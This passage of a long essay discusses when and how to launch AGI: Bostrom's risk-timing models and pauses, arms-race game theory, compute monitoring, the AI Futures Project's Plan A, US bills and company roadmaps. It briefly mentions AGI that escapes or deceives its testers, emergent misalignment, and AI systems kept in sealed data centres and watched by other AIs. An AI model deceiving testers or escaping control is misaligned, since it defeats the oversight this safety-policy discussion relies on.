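Even if the rest of the calculation is right, the waits in the table are too short, because the model overstates near-term deaths. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the world's population. The model's constant death rate of 1/40 a year is 2.5%, more than three times as high. Both rates are compatible with an average of 40 more years of life, because in reality most deaths come late in life.

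If 0.75% replaces 2.5% in the calculation based only on years of life, the risk at which launching becomes better than waiting falls from 18.6% to about 6%. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so the correction gets smaller over longer waits and matters most for decisions about the next few years.

The best timing also differs from person to person. With 10% yearly safety progress, an 80-year-old who expects to live another eight years is best off if AGI is launched at any risk below 54%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate assumed in the model for everyone after a successful launch, so they lose almost nothing by waiting a few years. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that a policy which gives extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier date, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time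 to wait.

### Reach the harbour quickly, then pause

The analysis so far has treated a year of safety work as equally effective whenever it happens. Bostrom thinks researchers will learn fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when they can study the actual system and use it in their work. He therefore divides the wait into the time before anyone can build AGI and a deliberate pause between building it and releasing it widely.

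In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. Once AGI exists, the rate jumps to 70% a year for about three and a half months, then drops to 25% for a year, 5% for five years and finally 2%. Researchers would remove about 30% of the remaining risk in those first few months, compared with 23% in the five years before.

If the starting risk is 50%, the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years, just long enough to get through the period of fast safety progress. The best pause is about nine months if the starting risk is 20%, and five years if it is 95%. Longer pauses would make the system safer, but too slowly to make up for the deaths and postponed benefits.

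Bostrom finds the pause so productive that it would often be better to reach AGI sooner and then pause, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the same scenario with a 50% starting risk, the best plan is to get AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch comes five years earlier than it would with the same pause and no rush.

The model's high death rate favours speed here too. Launching earlier would carry a 26% risk of catastrophe, compared with 20% for launching later. With 8.3 billion people, that difference amounts to about 500 million more expected deaths. At the real death rate, about 310 million people would die during the five-year delay, so counting deaths alone, launching earlier would cause about 1.6 times as many as it would prevent. Discounting and the better quality of life after AGI still favour launching earlier,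 but the case is much closer than in the model.

The advice to pause *after* AGI exists is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the rush. It also fits experience with today's models, where researchers found emergent misalignment only by experimenting on systems capable enough to show it. But it assumes people can safely study the finished system. If an AGI can escape or deceive its testers, the pause may begin too late.

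### A rule instead of a date

Researchers might learn during the pause that the system is safer or more dangerous than they had thought. Bostrom models this with tests in which a system's chance of failing equals its current risk, so a system with a 95% risk nearly always fails. These tests are crude, because a system with a 20% risk would still pass five in a row about a third of the time.

Even so, tests improve the expected result in two scenarios. In the scenario with AGI five years away, a decision-maker who doesn't know the starting risk and has no tests should pause for 1.3 years. With tests, the average pause rises to 3.2 years and the average risk at launch falls from 20% to 17%. In the other scenario, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raise the risk, because people no longer have to hold back systems that keep passing.

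This is a reason not to fix the date of AGI in advance. People could instead agree beforehand which test results would justify a launch and which would require more work, then set the date based on the results. But real tests can be less reliable than the ones in the model. The retrained AI models that Dubiński and colleagues studied passed the standard test but failed a slightly altered one. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

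### Pauses that do harm

Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or even a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause comes too early and nothing seems to happen, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Work might move to less careful countries or go underground. An exemption for national security could push AI into military hands. A short pause could turn into a permanent ban.

Repeating the model's calculation each year for the people then alive would give a shorter wait each time, because the risk falls in the meantime, so one reader was wrong to think that the model would lead to endless delay. Real decision-makers could still put off the launch forever. Bostrom points out that if they are always people in good health, they will always have a personal reason to wait a few more decades.

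The best-known danger of a pause is a build-up of computing power. If developers stop training larger models but chips keep improving, whoever trains the next model can take one very large step instead of several small ones. If AI chips keep doubling in performance per dollar about every two and a half years, a pause of 1.3 years would let developers buy 1.4 times as much computing power for the same money. A ten-year pause would let them buy 16 times as much, and a twenty-year pause 256 times as much. Better algorithms could make the jump even larger.

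Society would also miss the chance to get used to intermediate systems. In the extreme case Bostrom describes, the pause lasts until a dangerous model can run on an ordinary home computer, when nobody can control who has such a model.

This is a good argument against a long pause that covers only the training of models. It is weak against a pause of a few months, and it may overstate the effect of a long one, because chipmakers would have less money for research if AI companies stopped buying. A critic in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* replied that a successful pause would also halt progress in chips and algorithms. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want such a ban, covering AI infrastructure and research into better algorithms. It would allow less of a build-up but be much harder to enforce.

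Bostrom considers it less risky for the leading developer to pause alone and use its lead for safety work. This requires no new authority, and the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He estimates that current leads are a few months. In his scenarios, that is long enough for the most productive part of the pause, but not for the following year of fairly fast progress.

### Objections to counting only the living

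Many readers objected that the 2026 paper leaves out most of what people care about. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people alive today want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later date, while concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He said the wish for the world to continue belonged in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he had put off and might never write.

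That omission greatly changes the dates. Another reader recalculated the version that counts only years of life, supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly safety progress, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. The longer wait would reduce life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the risk of extinction from about 19% to about 6%.

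A small sacrifice has such a large effect partly because the original best date is hardly better than nearby dates. In this example, waiting the recommended eight months adds less than one year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years, so someone with even a mild concern for the future has little reason to stick to that date.

The same reader also restated the bargain. Measured by average life expectancy, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second deal monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the first is worse, because the 3% who survive the second could have descendants. Bostrom replied that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people differently from letting technology advance, even when average life expectancy is the same, and that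 his later models consider more than that average.

Others applied the method to earlier generations. Suppose someone had offered people in 1900 a 5% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 95% chance of immediate extinction. That averages 70 years of life, more than most of them had left. If they had counted only themselves, they should have accepted, and we would almost certainly not exist.

Bostrom said in the discussion that he does not endorse this viewpoint as a complete morality. He wanted to know what it implies because it may be one part of a more plausible view. He also argued that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. They do, but that doesn't make them indifferent to extinction. A government that spends little on people in the year 5000 could still refuse a 20% risk that its country will cease to exist this decade.

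Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his thinking about AI, argues in *Full speed ahead!* that nobody should launch superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of death in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom never mentions consent.

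Kulveit had similarly complained that the surgery comparison ignores the patient's wishes. Bostrom answered that a patient still makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can help whoever decides. But a patient normally consents only to their own operation, whereas some people would face the risks of AGI because others had voted for it.

The model also assumes that everyone benefits equally. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires received the treatment, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 1 in 80,000. Accounting for outcomes worse than death would also lower the acceptable risk. One reader feared that powerful people might use an obedient AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, a possibility the calculation leaves out.

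### Longer lives without superintelligence

The urgency in the 2026 paper comes from ageing, so a way to treat ageing without AGI would make launching AGI much less urgent. Bostrom considers a case in which the death rate falls, before AGI is launched, to the level he expects after it. With a 3% discount rate, a starting risk of 80% and AGI already possible, the best pause in one scenario grows from 6.3 years to 18. With a 1.5% discount rate, it grows to 34 years. At lower starting risks, the pauses change much less.

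If people became confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90% within five years, Bostrom says it might make sense to launch AGI 50 years from now. Most people could expect to live to see it, and their risk of dying during the wait would be about the same as over ten years today.

A reader complained, fairly, that he never estimates the chance of such a breakthrough, although he models safety progress in great detail. In most of the tables that chance is effectively zero, and even a modest chance would favour waiting.

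Others brought up cryonics, which had first led Feinberg to write about humanity's goals. If doctors can preserve the dying well enough for a later superintelligence to revive them, far fewer lives would be lost by waiting. Bostrom thought there was a decent chance current methods already work, but noted that hardly anyone uses them. He agreed that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would be a good way to make a later date better for people alive today. Progress against ageing had been slow, he said, but AI might speed it up before reaching superintelligence. He saw this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

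It is also a reason to consider what kind of AI to build. If specialised systems like Drexler's services could find the treatments, people could cure ageing soon and still take their time over a general agent. Nobody knows how far such systems could get, but they might be an option to try first.

### How much time is there?

Planners could try things with ten years before AGI that they could not try with one, and forecasters disagree about how much time is left. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines in November 2026. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all its contributors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence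 is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for the full automation of work. Automating all work is harder than automating AI research, so the gap between the two forecasts is slightly smaller than it looks. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, rapid self-improvement will produce AI better than any human expert.

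In Bostrom's scenarios, a long pause is more valuable if AGI is possible soon, because researchers will have done less safety work beforehand. Under one set of assumptions, with a starting risk of 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years if AGI is possible now and 1.3 years if it is ten years away. So if the AI Futures Project is right about the timing, people need to prepare for a longer pause and have about a year to do it.

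The Millennium Project's shortest estimate for completing an AGI treaty is ten years. If it took that long, a treaty begun now would be ready before Erdil's median date, but far too late for the AI Futures Project's forecast. Even on Erdil's figures, there is a one-in-five chance that the world will need the plan within about two years.

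## Who would decide, and could the decision bind competitors?

Bostrom assumes in his calculations that someone can choose when humanity launches superintelligence, but nobody currently has that role. Good wanted the United Nations to decide, and Feinberg wanted everyone to decide. The early AGI community argued mostly about the much smaller group of people who would write the code.

### A trusted few

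In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) accuses Bostrom and Yudkowsky of "Friendly AI vanguardism", the belief that a safe superintelligence is so hard to build that the world should trust only a small, unusually rational elite to work on it. He remembers the Singularity Institute's early plan as gathering brilliant technologists to build a Friendly AI in secret and save the world with it.

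Yudkowsky had given him grounds for the charge. Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 left the programming of the final AI to the engineers, and he doubted that even a vote of the whole planet would help. He did not want the engineers to write their own preferences into the AI, and his proposal of coherent extrapolated volition would base its goals on what everyone wants. But a small team would still choose the method for working that out.

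In his book, Bostrom described an international project to build a safe superintelligence under extremely tight control. Its scientists might have to live in isolation, with one carefully vetted channel to the outside world. He added that all of humanity could sponsor such a project, perhaps through the UN General Assembly, even if it employed only one scientist. Goertzel asked who that scientist would be and suggested Yudkowsky.

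His objection conflates setting the aims with doing the work, which Bostrom separated. A city can vote for a bridge and then hire a few engineers to build it. In Bostrom's sketch, delegates from nearly every state would have a say in the machine's purpose, which is more than any AI company offers them today. The sketch is weakest on verification. The delegates would need to know whether the isolated scientist had built what they asked for, but the secrecy that keeps the design from terrorists would also keep it from most of the experts they might consult.

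Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer and developer of educational technology, told Goertzel that restricting AGI to a chosen few was "the highway to tyranny". He said that whoever had guns and money would control the few, and he feared AGIs that would destroy most of mankind on their behalf.

Bostrom wanted a small group for a practical reason. He thought progress on controlling a superintelligence might depend on extreme intellectual ability, and that trial and error could contribute little. If so, most people could not help, even if they had a vote. Experience with today's models counts against this, since researchers discovered emergent misalignment, and how fixes for it fail, through trial and error.

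Goertzel offered OpenCog as the opposite approach. An open-source project can draw on technical and moral insight from around the world, and he guessed it would lead to several AGIs that keep one another in balance. He accepted that people with bad aims could copy the code in private and build killer robots. Open development also makes a collective decision *not* to build AGI harder to keep, because it spreads the ability to build it. If most of the contributors decide to wait ten years, the rest can copy the code and carry on.

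Goertzel did not consistently favor openness either. In the same review, he defended his proposed AI Nanny while granting that it would be a kind of police state. He thought compassion and material abundance would make it very different from past police states. Tsegaye's question about who controls the few also applies to the people who would program the Nanny.

By 2015 Goertzel could see that Google, Baidu, Facebook and IBM were driving progress, rather than a UN elite or his own volunteers. Yudkowsky has since moved away from the idea of a small team that builds the machine. The website of his 2025 book with Nate Soares includes a draft treaty, and *Article VII* of that treaty would have an international agency monitor AI chips everywhere. The agency would adapt its checks to how likely each group of chips is to run AI and how sensitive those chips are for national security. The charge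 of elitism fits Yudkowsky's earlier views better, since this treaty would restrict brilliant researchers along with everybody else.

### De Garis's war

Hugo de Garis, an Australian who spent the 1990s trying to build artificial brains, expected the argument over whether to build such machines to end in war. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he divided people into Cosmists, who see building godlike machines as humanity's destiny, and Terrans, who think no benefit can justify the risk of extinction. ("Artilect" is short for "artificial intellect".) He thought the Terrans would have to attack before the Cosmists succeeded, because afterwards it would be too late. He expected the war to be fought with late twenty-first-century weapons and to kill billions of people.

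So far there is a middle position that most people could accept, and the forecast depends on there being none. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, report that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival developers, soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. De Garis would have counted these company heads as Cosmists, but they are asking for limits on their own work.

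His point about striking early is harder to dismiss. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals in which the United States and China restrain each other by threatening to sabotage or destroy the other's data centres. The attackers would be states, and they might fear a rival's control of the machine more than the machine itself, but they would have the same reason to act before it was finished.

### Two teams and a shortcut

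A race to build AI can be dangerous whatever the competitors think of AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team that lowers its safety by 0.1 can therefore overtake a rival that was less than 0.1 ahead.

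A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

If two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1 know neither their own capability nor each other's, they are in identical positions, so they choose the same *s* and each wins half the time. If one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*. An extra win is worth *s*, so it gains *s* × *ε*. But its AI is also more likely to fail in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses *ε*/2. Cutting safety therefore benefits a team as long as *s* is above 1/2. Both teams keep cutting until *s* = 1/2, and the world faces a 50% risk of disaster. If both had kept to full safety, each would still have won half the time, with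 no risk.

For *n* teams the same reasoning gives

risk = 1 − *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or zero if *µ* is at least *e* × *n*. Five teams run a risk of 80%. Each has only a one-in-five chance of winning anyway, so it loses less by making its own AI more dangerous.

The risk is higher when the teams know more. If each of the two teams learns its own capability, its best choice is *s* = *c*/2, so a weak team chooses less safety than a strong one. The stronger team wins with an average capability of 2/3, so its average safety is 1/3 and the risk is 67%. If the teams also know each other's capability, the leader chooses only as much safety as its lead. If it chose more, the other team could overtake it by cutting its own safety and still have some chance of success. The average lead is 1/3, so the risk is again 67%.

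| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Halving the enmity between teams lowers the risk, and so does doubling *µ*, which makes skill matter more and shortcuts less. In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's capabilities, including their own. Whether hiding capabilities only from *rivals* lowers the risk depends on the other parameters. Extra teams usually add risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

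Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams build trust, agree on common aims or merge. They also suggest steering research towards methods where recklessness brings little advantage. Their main example makes the harsh assumption that teams have an enmity of 1, which means a team considers a competitor's success as bad as a catastrophe that might kill its own staff. But with five teams, the risk of catastrophe in their model is still 50% at an enmity of only 0.4, even if no team knows its own capability or anyone else's.

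### Rivals who can watch each other

In that model, each team chooses its level of safety once. Real developers see each other's products and can speed up or slow down at any time. Fudenberg and Koh analyze two firms that can do this. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster becomes possible only once the leading firm's AI goes beyond what people know how to make safe. It can then happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.

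The firms race if the danger is small and pace themselves if it is large. When they pace themselves, a leading firm stops and waits for safety knowledge to catch up, while two tied firms advance together as fast as that knowledge grows. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or pacing can last, because each firm does best to copy the other. An agreement is most useful in this range, since neither firm would want to break it if it expected the other to keep it.

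Suppose that going at full speed makes both firms' profits grow 20% a year, and that safety knowledge advances half as fast. Pacing then costs the firms ten percentage points of growth, so they are better off pacing together than racing together only if racing carries a risk of disaster above about 10% a year. Most people would want them to slow down at a much lower risk, but the firms in the model lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted the losses to everyone else.

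*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a simpler game, where two players each commit to developing either safely or unsafely. Two safe players expect 59 points each. An unsafe player with a safe rival expects about 122 points if there is no disaster and nothing if there is one. Safe play by both lasts only if the chance of disaster is at least 51.5%, and unsafe play by both remains possible until the chance reaches 92.1%.

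Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about information. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more from cheating and pacing is harder to sustain. The results differ because teams can do different things with what they learn. If each team chooses only once, learning that a rival is close behind just gives it a reason to hurry, whereas teams that can respond to each other can also use that information to catch cheating. AI companies have been releasing models every few months, which is closer to the case where teams can respond. But the final stage, in which AI automates AI research inside one company, might be over before anyone else sees it.

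Few insiders expect the leader to hold back much on its own at that point. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, asked about a hundred people at a talk how far ahead the first company to automate its AI research would be, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. Some 40% of them were from leading AI companies. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that the typical answer, by show of hands, was a three-month lead, with a third of it, or one month, given up for safety. At the fastest rate of safety progress in Bostrom's scenarios, 70% a year, a month removes about a tenth of the remaining risk.

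### What a high price does to the race

If AGI is expensive to develop, the cost keeps most competitors out, which lowers the number of teams, *n*. It can also raise the enmity between them, *e*, because a company that has borrowed tens of billions of dollars may not survive a rival's success. In the version of the model where no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, the risk depends only on the product of *n* and *e*. Five teams with an enmity of 0.4 run a 50% risk, and so do two teams with an enmity of 1, so a cost that drives out three of the five teams could leave the risk unchanged.

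The price of training helps more clearly by making the remaining developers easy to find. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for a UN advisory board, says that the computing used to train leading models has doubled roughly every six months for the past decade, a millionfold increase. Training at this scale takes large data centres full of chips, which inspectors can monitor much more easily than data sets or ideas.

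Some of the monitoring needs no new technology. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. The obstacle is getting permission to enter. A more technical option is to check a chip's location remotely. For example, a server at a known place could send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, members of the US Senate and House introduced matching bills in May 2025, both called the Chip Security Act, that would require a location check in chips under export control.

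An inspector can tell little about what a chip is doing from its location. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or train a forbidden model, and an inspector who read everything they process would learn a company's trade secrets and perhaps military secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics and still concludes that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require states to design special-purpose verification hardware and install it in the data centres.

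Nobody has installed such a system worldwide, and existing export controls have gaps. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China lawfully buys large volumes of advanced chips and gets around the controls by renting others through the cloud. An inspector could correctly count a rented chip in a third country without learning that a Chinese developer is using it to train a model.

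Falling costs are a more lasting threat to monitoring. Counting works because dangerous training needs a building at least the size of a warehouse. If better software lets someone do the same training on a university department's computers, there will be too many places to inspect. That point keeps getting closer for any given level of ability. The price of running a model of fixed quality fell more than a hundredfold in under two years. The newest models still need enormous data centres, so governments can use monitoring to see who is at the frontier now, but it gets steadily worse at stopping others from reaching the same level later.

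### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for using this opportunity is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan takes the form of a story in which the United States chooses wisely, every other country behaves as it realistically would, and governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

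Plan A's two main goals are to avoid extinction and to avoid the outcome Tsegaye feared. Qubit reports that AI Futures Project puts the chance of misaligned AI causing extinction at between 10 and 30%. On the second danger, the project's scenario, *AI 2040*, warns that if one company succeeds in making its AI obedient, a handful of people could control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months.

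Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a writer who helped with parts of the text, and the unofficial *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* give the main steps:

1. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop racing. They declare their computing infrastructure, and new training runs pause while they negotiate the details.
2. They take joint control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies design or make these, and auditors check that they ship them only to licensed customers.
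3. They trace the chips that already exist, through sales records and the huge amounts of power that large data centres use. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
4. They move those chips to licensed data centres, where each side can inspect the other's. The monitoring devices would take one or two years to develop.
5. In the early 2030s training resumes under a limit on how capable AI may be, which both countries raise at the same time. Companies must publish their algorithms, but not their models' weights.
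6. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as able as the best human experts. They keep these AIs in sealed data centres and use them to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.
7. Around 2040, if they are certain that the AIs are aligned, they go on to superintelligence.

The existing companies would keep building and selling AI throughout. Dozens more around the world would catch up with them, because everyone could read the research.

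Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and that customers would need permission to resell chips. It compares these requirements to the rules that have covered foods such as eggs or milk for decades.

To punish cheating, each side would build its new data centres where the other could easily reach them. In the story, China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would advance on the Chinese computers, and China would destroy the computers before those forces arrived. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed. Each side would lose most of its new computing power if it walked out, so neither would gain much by doing so.

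The AI Futures Project has some sympathy for stopping completely, which it calls Plan S, but thinks a halt would plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so. Astral Codex Ten points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia had suspended it. The 1.5% of chips that a country might hide is another reason not to stop. That share is about one sixty-seventh of the country's computing power. If better software halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after about six years the hidden chips could train what the whole stock can train today. The AI Futures Project expects a secret project to need more than ten years to set off an intelligence explosion, so it wants the work finished before then.

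### What the critics say

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical reply, objects that Plan A contains only half a deal, because the plan explains at length how governments would see all uses of computing but has no real procedure for deciding which uses to allow.

*Total research transparency would be nice*, a supporter's post, describes a procedure in which the parties see all of each other's research, discuss anything one of them dislikes, and perhaps agree to ban it. This leaves open what happens while they disagree. The overall limit on capability seems to stay in place, since both countries have to raise it together and either can refuse. But if one side considers a new training method dangerous and the other considers it harmless, work on it could continue until both agree to stop, or stop until both agree to continue. A cautious country would want to know which rule applied before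 signing.

Openness also helps cheats. A commenter on the forum post announcing *AI 2040* warned that limits on giant data centres may not be enough if researchers keep publishing, because someone may find an algorithm efficient enough to run without one. Under Plan A, everyone could read that algorithm, including whoever runs the hidden 1.5%. The AI Futures Project wants to keep model weights secret partly because a covert project could use them, but the same reasoning applies to some algorithms.

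Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, accepts that large data centres and chip factories are fairly easy to observe. But he thinks *AI 2040* wrongly treats this as evidence that states would agree to its plan, and treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with a say. He also doubts that exposed data centres would keep the peace. Nuclear deterrence works because a country can hit back even after a surprise attack, so it can wait to find out whether an alarm is false. A country whose computers are next to its rival's army has to use, move or destroy them before the rival reaches them.

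I find that the strongest of the objections to the punishment scheme, and the plan's own authors partly concede it.

Thomas Larsen, a co-author, says that building more data centres during the deal is a good idea only if fast progress has large benefits and both verification and the mutual destruction of data centres are reliable. If the deal fails and the data centres survive, the race resumes with far more computing power than before.

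Others doubt that anyone would start such a plan. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says Plan A reads a bit like a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. The AI Futures Project itself expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies. It thinks China would agree because an enforced tie is better than losing. The deal therefore depends on the United States staying ahead and US leaders giving up that lead.

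Plan A's dates are already a problem. Its scenario puts the deal in 2029, a year before AI would have fully automated AI research. But in November 2026 the same group said that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. If the monitoring devices take until 2028 to develop, the two countries would have to begin with inspectors, cameras and a pause that neither could fully verify.

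Tsegaye might not be reassured either, because under Plan A two governments would make the decisions that a few companies make now. Astral Codex Ten describes the remaining countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Those countries would get data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth, but little power to refuse AGI.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. The news site Transformer describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All would leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in how much the government could decide in advance.

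| Proposal | What the government could decide beforehand |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan, revised version) | Whether to block a particular model as dangerous, but with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Whether a developer may release an advanced model at all, since release would need approval |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | How fast AI capabilities may grow, as well as whether to block a model |

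Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could not be sure in advance what it had to achieve, and the regulator would have to make its case for each model separately. The MONITOR Act reverses the default, so that a company cannot release a model until the government approves it. The government would control the release date, but by then the company would already have chosen the design and spent the money. Requiring approval for release also does little about models that a company uses only internally to speed up research, and that use may decide the race.

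The SAFE AI Act comes closest to planning the timing of AGI, because a limit on the growth of capabilities could apply before anyone had built a dangerous model. The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see unreleased work, and make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to others. Liability would give companies a reason to count some of the losses that the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model ignore. But most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if it were enacted in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028.

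A law that lets officials set the pace also needs a rule for when to use that power. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to specify in advance how far the automation of AI research can go before it is likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed that threshold, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or into spreading the AI they already have. Fist and colleagues are not certain that slowing down is worth it, and they want to avoid rules that put careful companies at a disadvantage or concentrate power in a few firms. Critics of the September proposal also worry about concentrated power, since limits on new models could protect the companies that already lead.

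None of the three bills would bind a developer in China. Plan A would, but only by treaty. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that the first principle of a deal with China would be to buy time, so that AI research makes progress every year without an intelligence explosion. A domestic law could also buy some time, and it could come sooner because it needs no foreign signature. But American companies would have to slow down before anyone could check whether their Chinese rivals were doing the same.

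## Is AGI now being built to a plan?

With no treaty or federal law to follow, the leading AI companies write their own plans, and they have published parts of them.

### Goals with dates

OpenAI has the most definite goals. In autumn 2025, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company reached the first goal on time and is making strong progress towards the second. OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher planned for 2028 would also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

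OpenAI assessed its own progress here, and its figures leave some room for argument. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day that a person worked. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intern can often need help with a day's work, so the agents may still fit that description, but they are a long way from a system that people can leave alone to run a research programme. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what they wrote.

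OpenAI's plan becomes vague at the next step, recursive self-improvement, in which an automated researcher builds a better automated researcher. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to get all the way there safely. It adds that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue, and that the decision must depend on keeping human control and on "informed democratic choices". The plan sets a date for the automated researcher but no date or procedure for the democratic choice about what to do with it. Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 similarly estimated times for the first stages but not for the seed AI, though OpenAI, unlike Yudkowsky, met its first date.

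Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published forecasts of AGI. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel prizewinners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. A month later, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that by 2030 AI could plausibly match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. These forecasts don't commit either company to anything, but a company that forecasts its own product is partly describing what it intends to build. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that before Anthropic went public in November 2026, it told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model Claude helps build the next.

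Anthropic's explicit goals are mostly about safety. In a post on its new safety policy, Anthropic (2026) says it wants to keep a central record of all its critical development work and use AI to search it for signs of trouble from staff or other AIs. It also wants to develop a method of attacking its own safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic will publicly grade its progress towards these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

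### What kind of AGI does OpenAI want?

In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the company's preference for gradual release in an essay called *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. He argued that releasing a series of steadily stronger systems would give people and governments time to understand them, adapt the economy and write rules, and would let the company learn from its mistakes while they were small. He wrote that most expert predictions in the field had been wrong so far, which made it very difficult to plan in a vacuum. Lindblom said much the same about government policy, and Goertzel about AGI.

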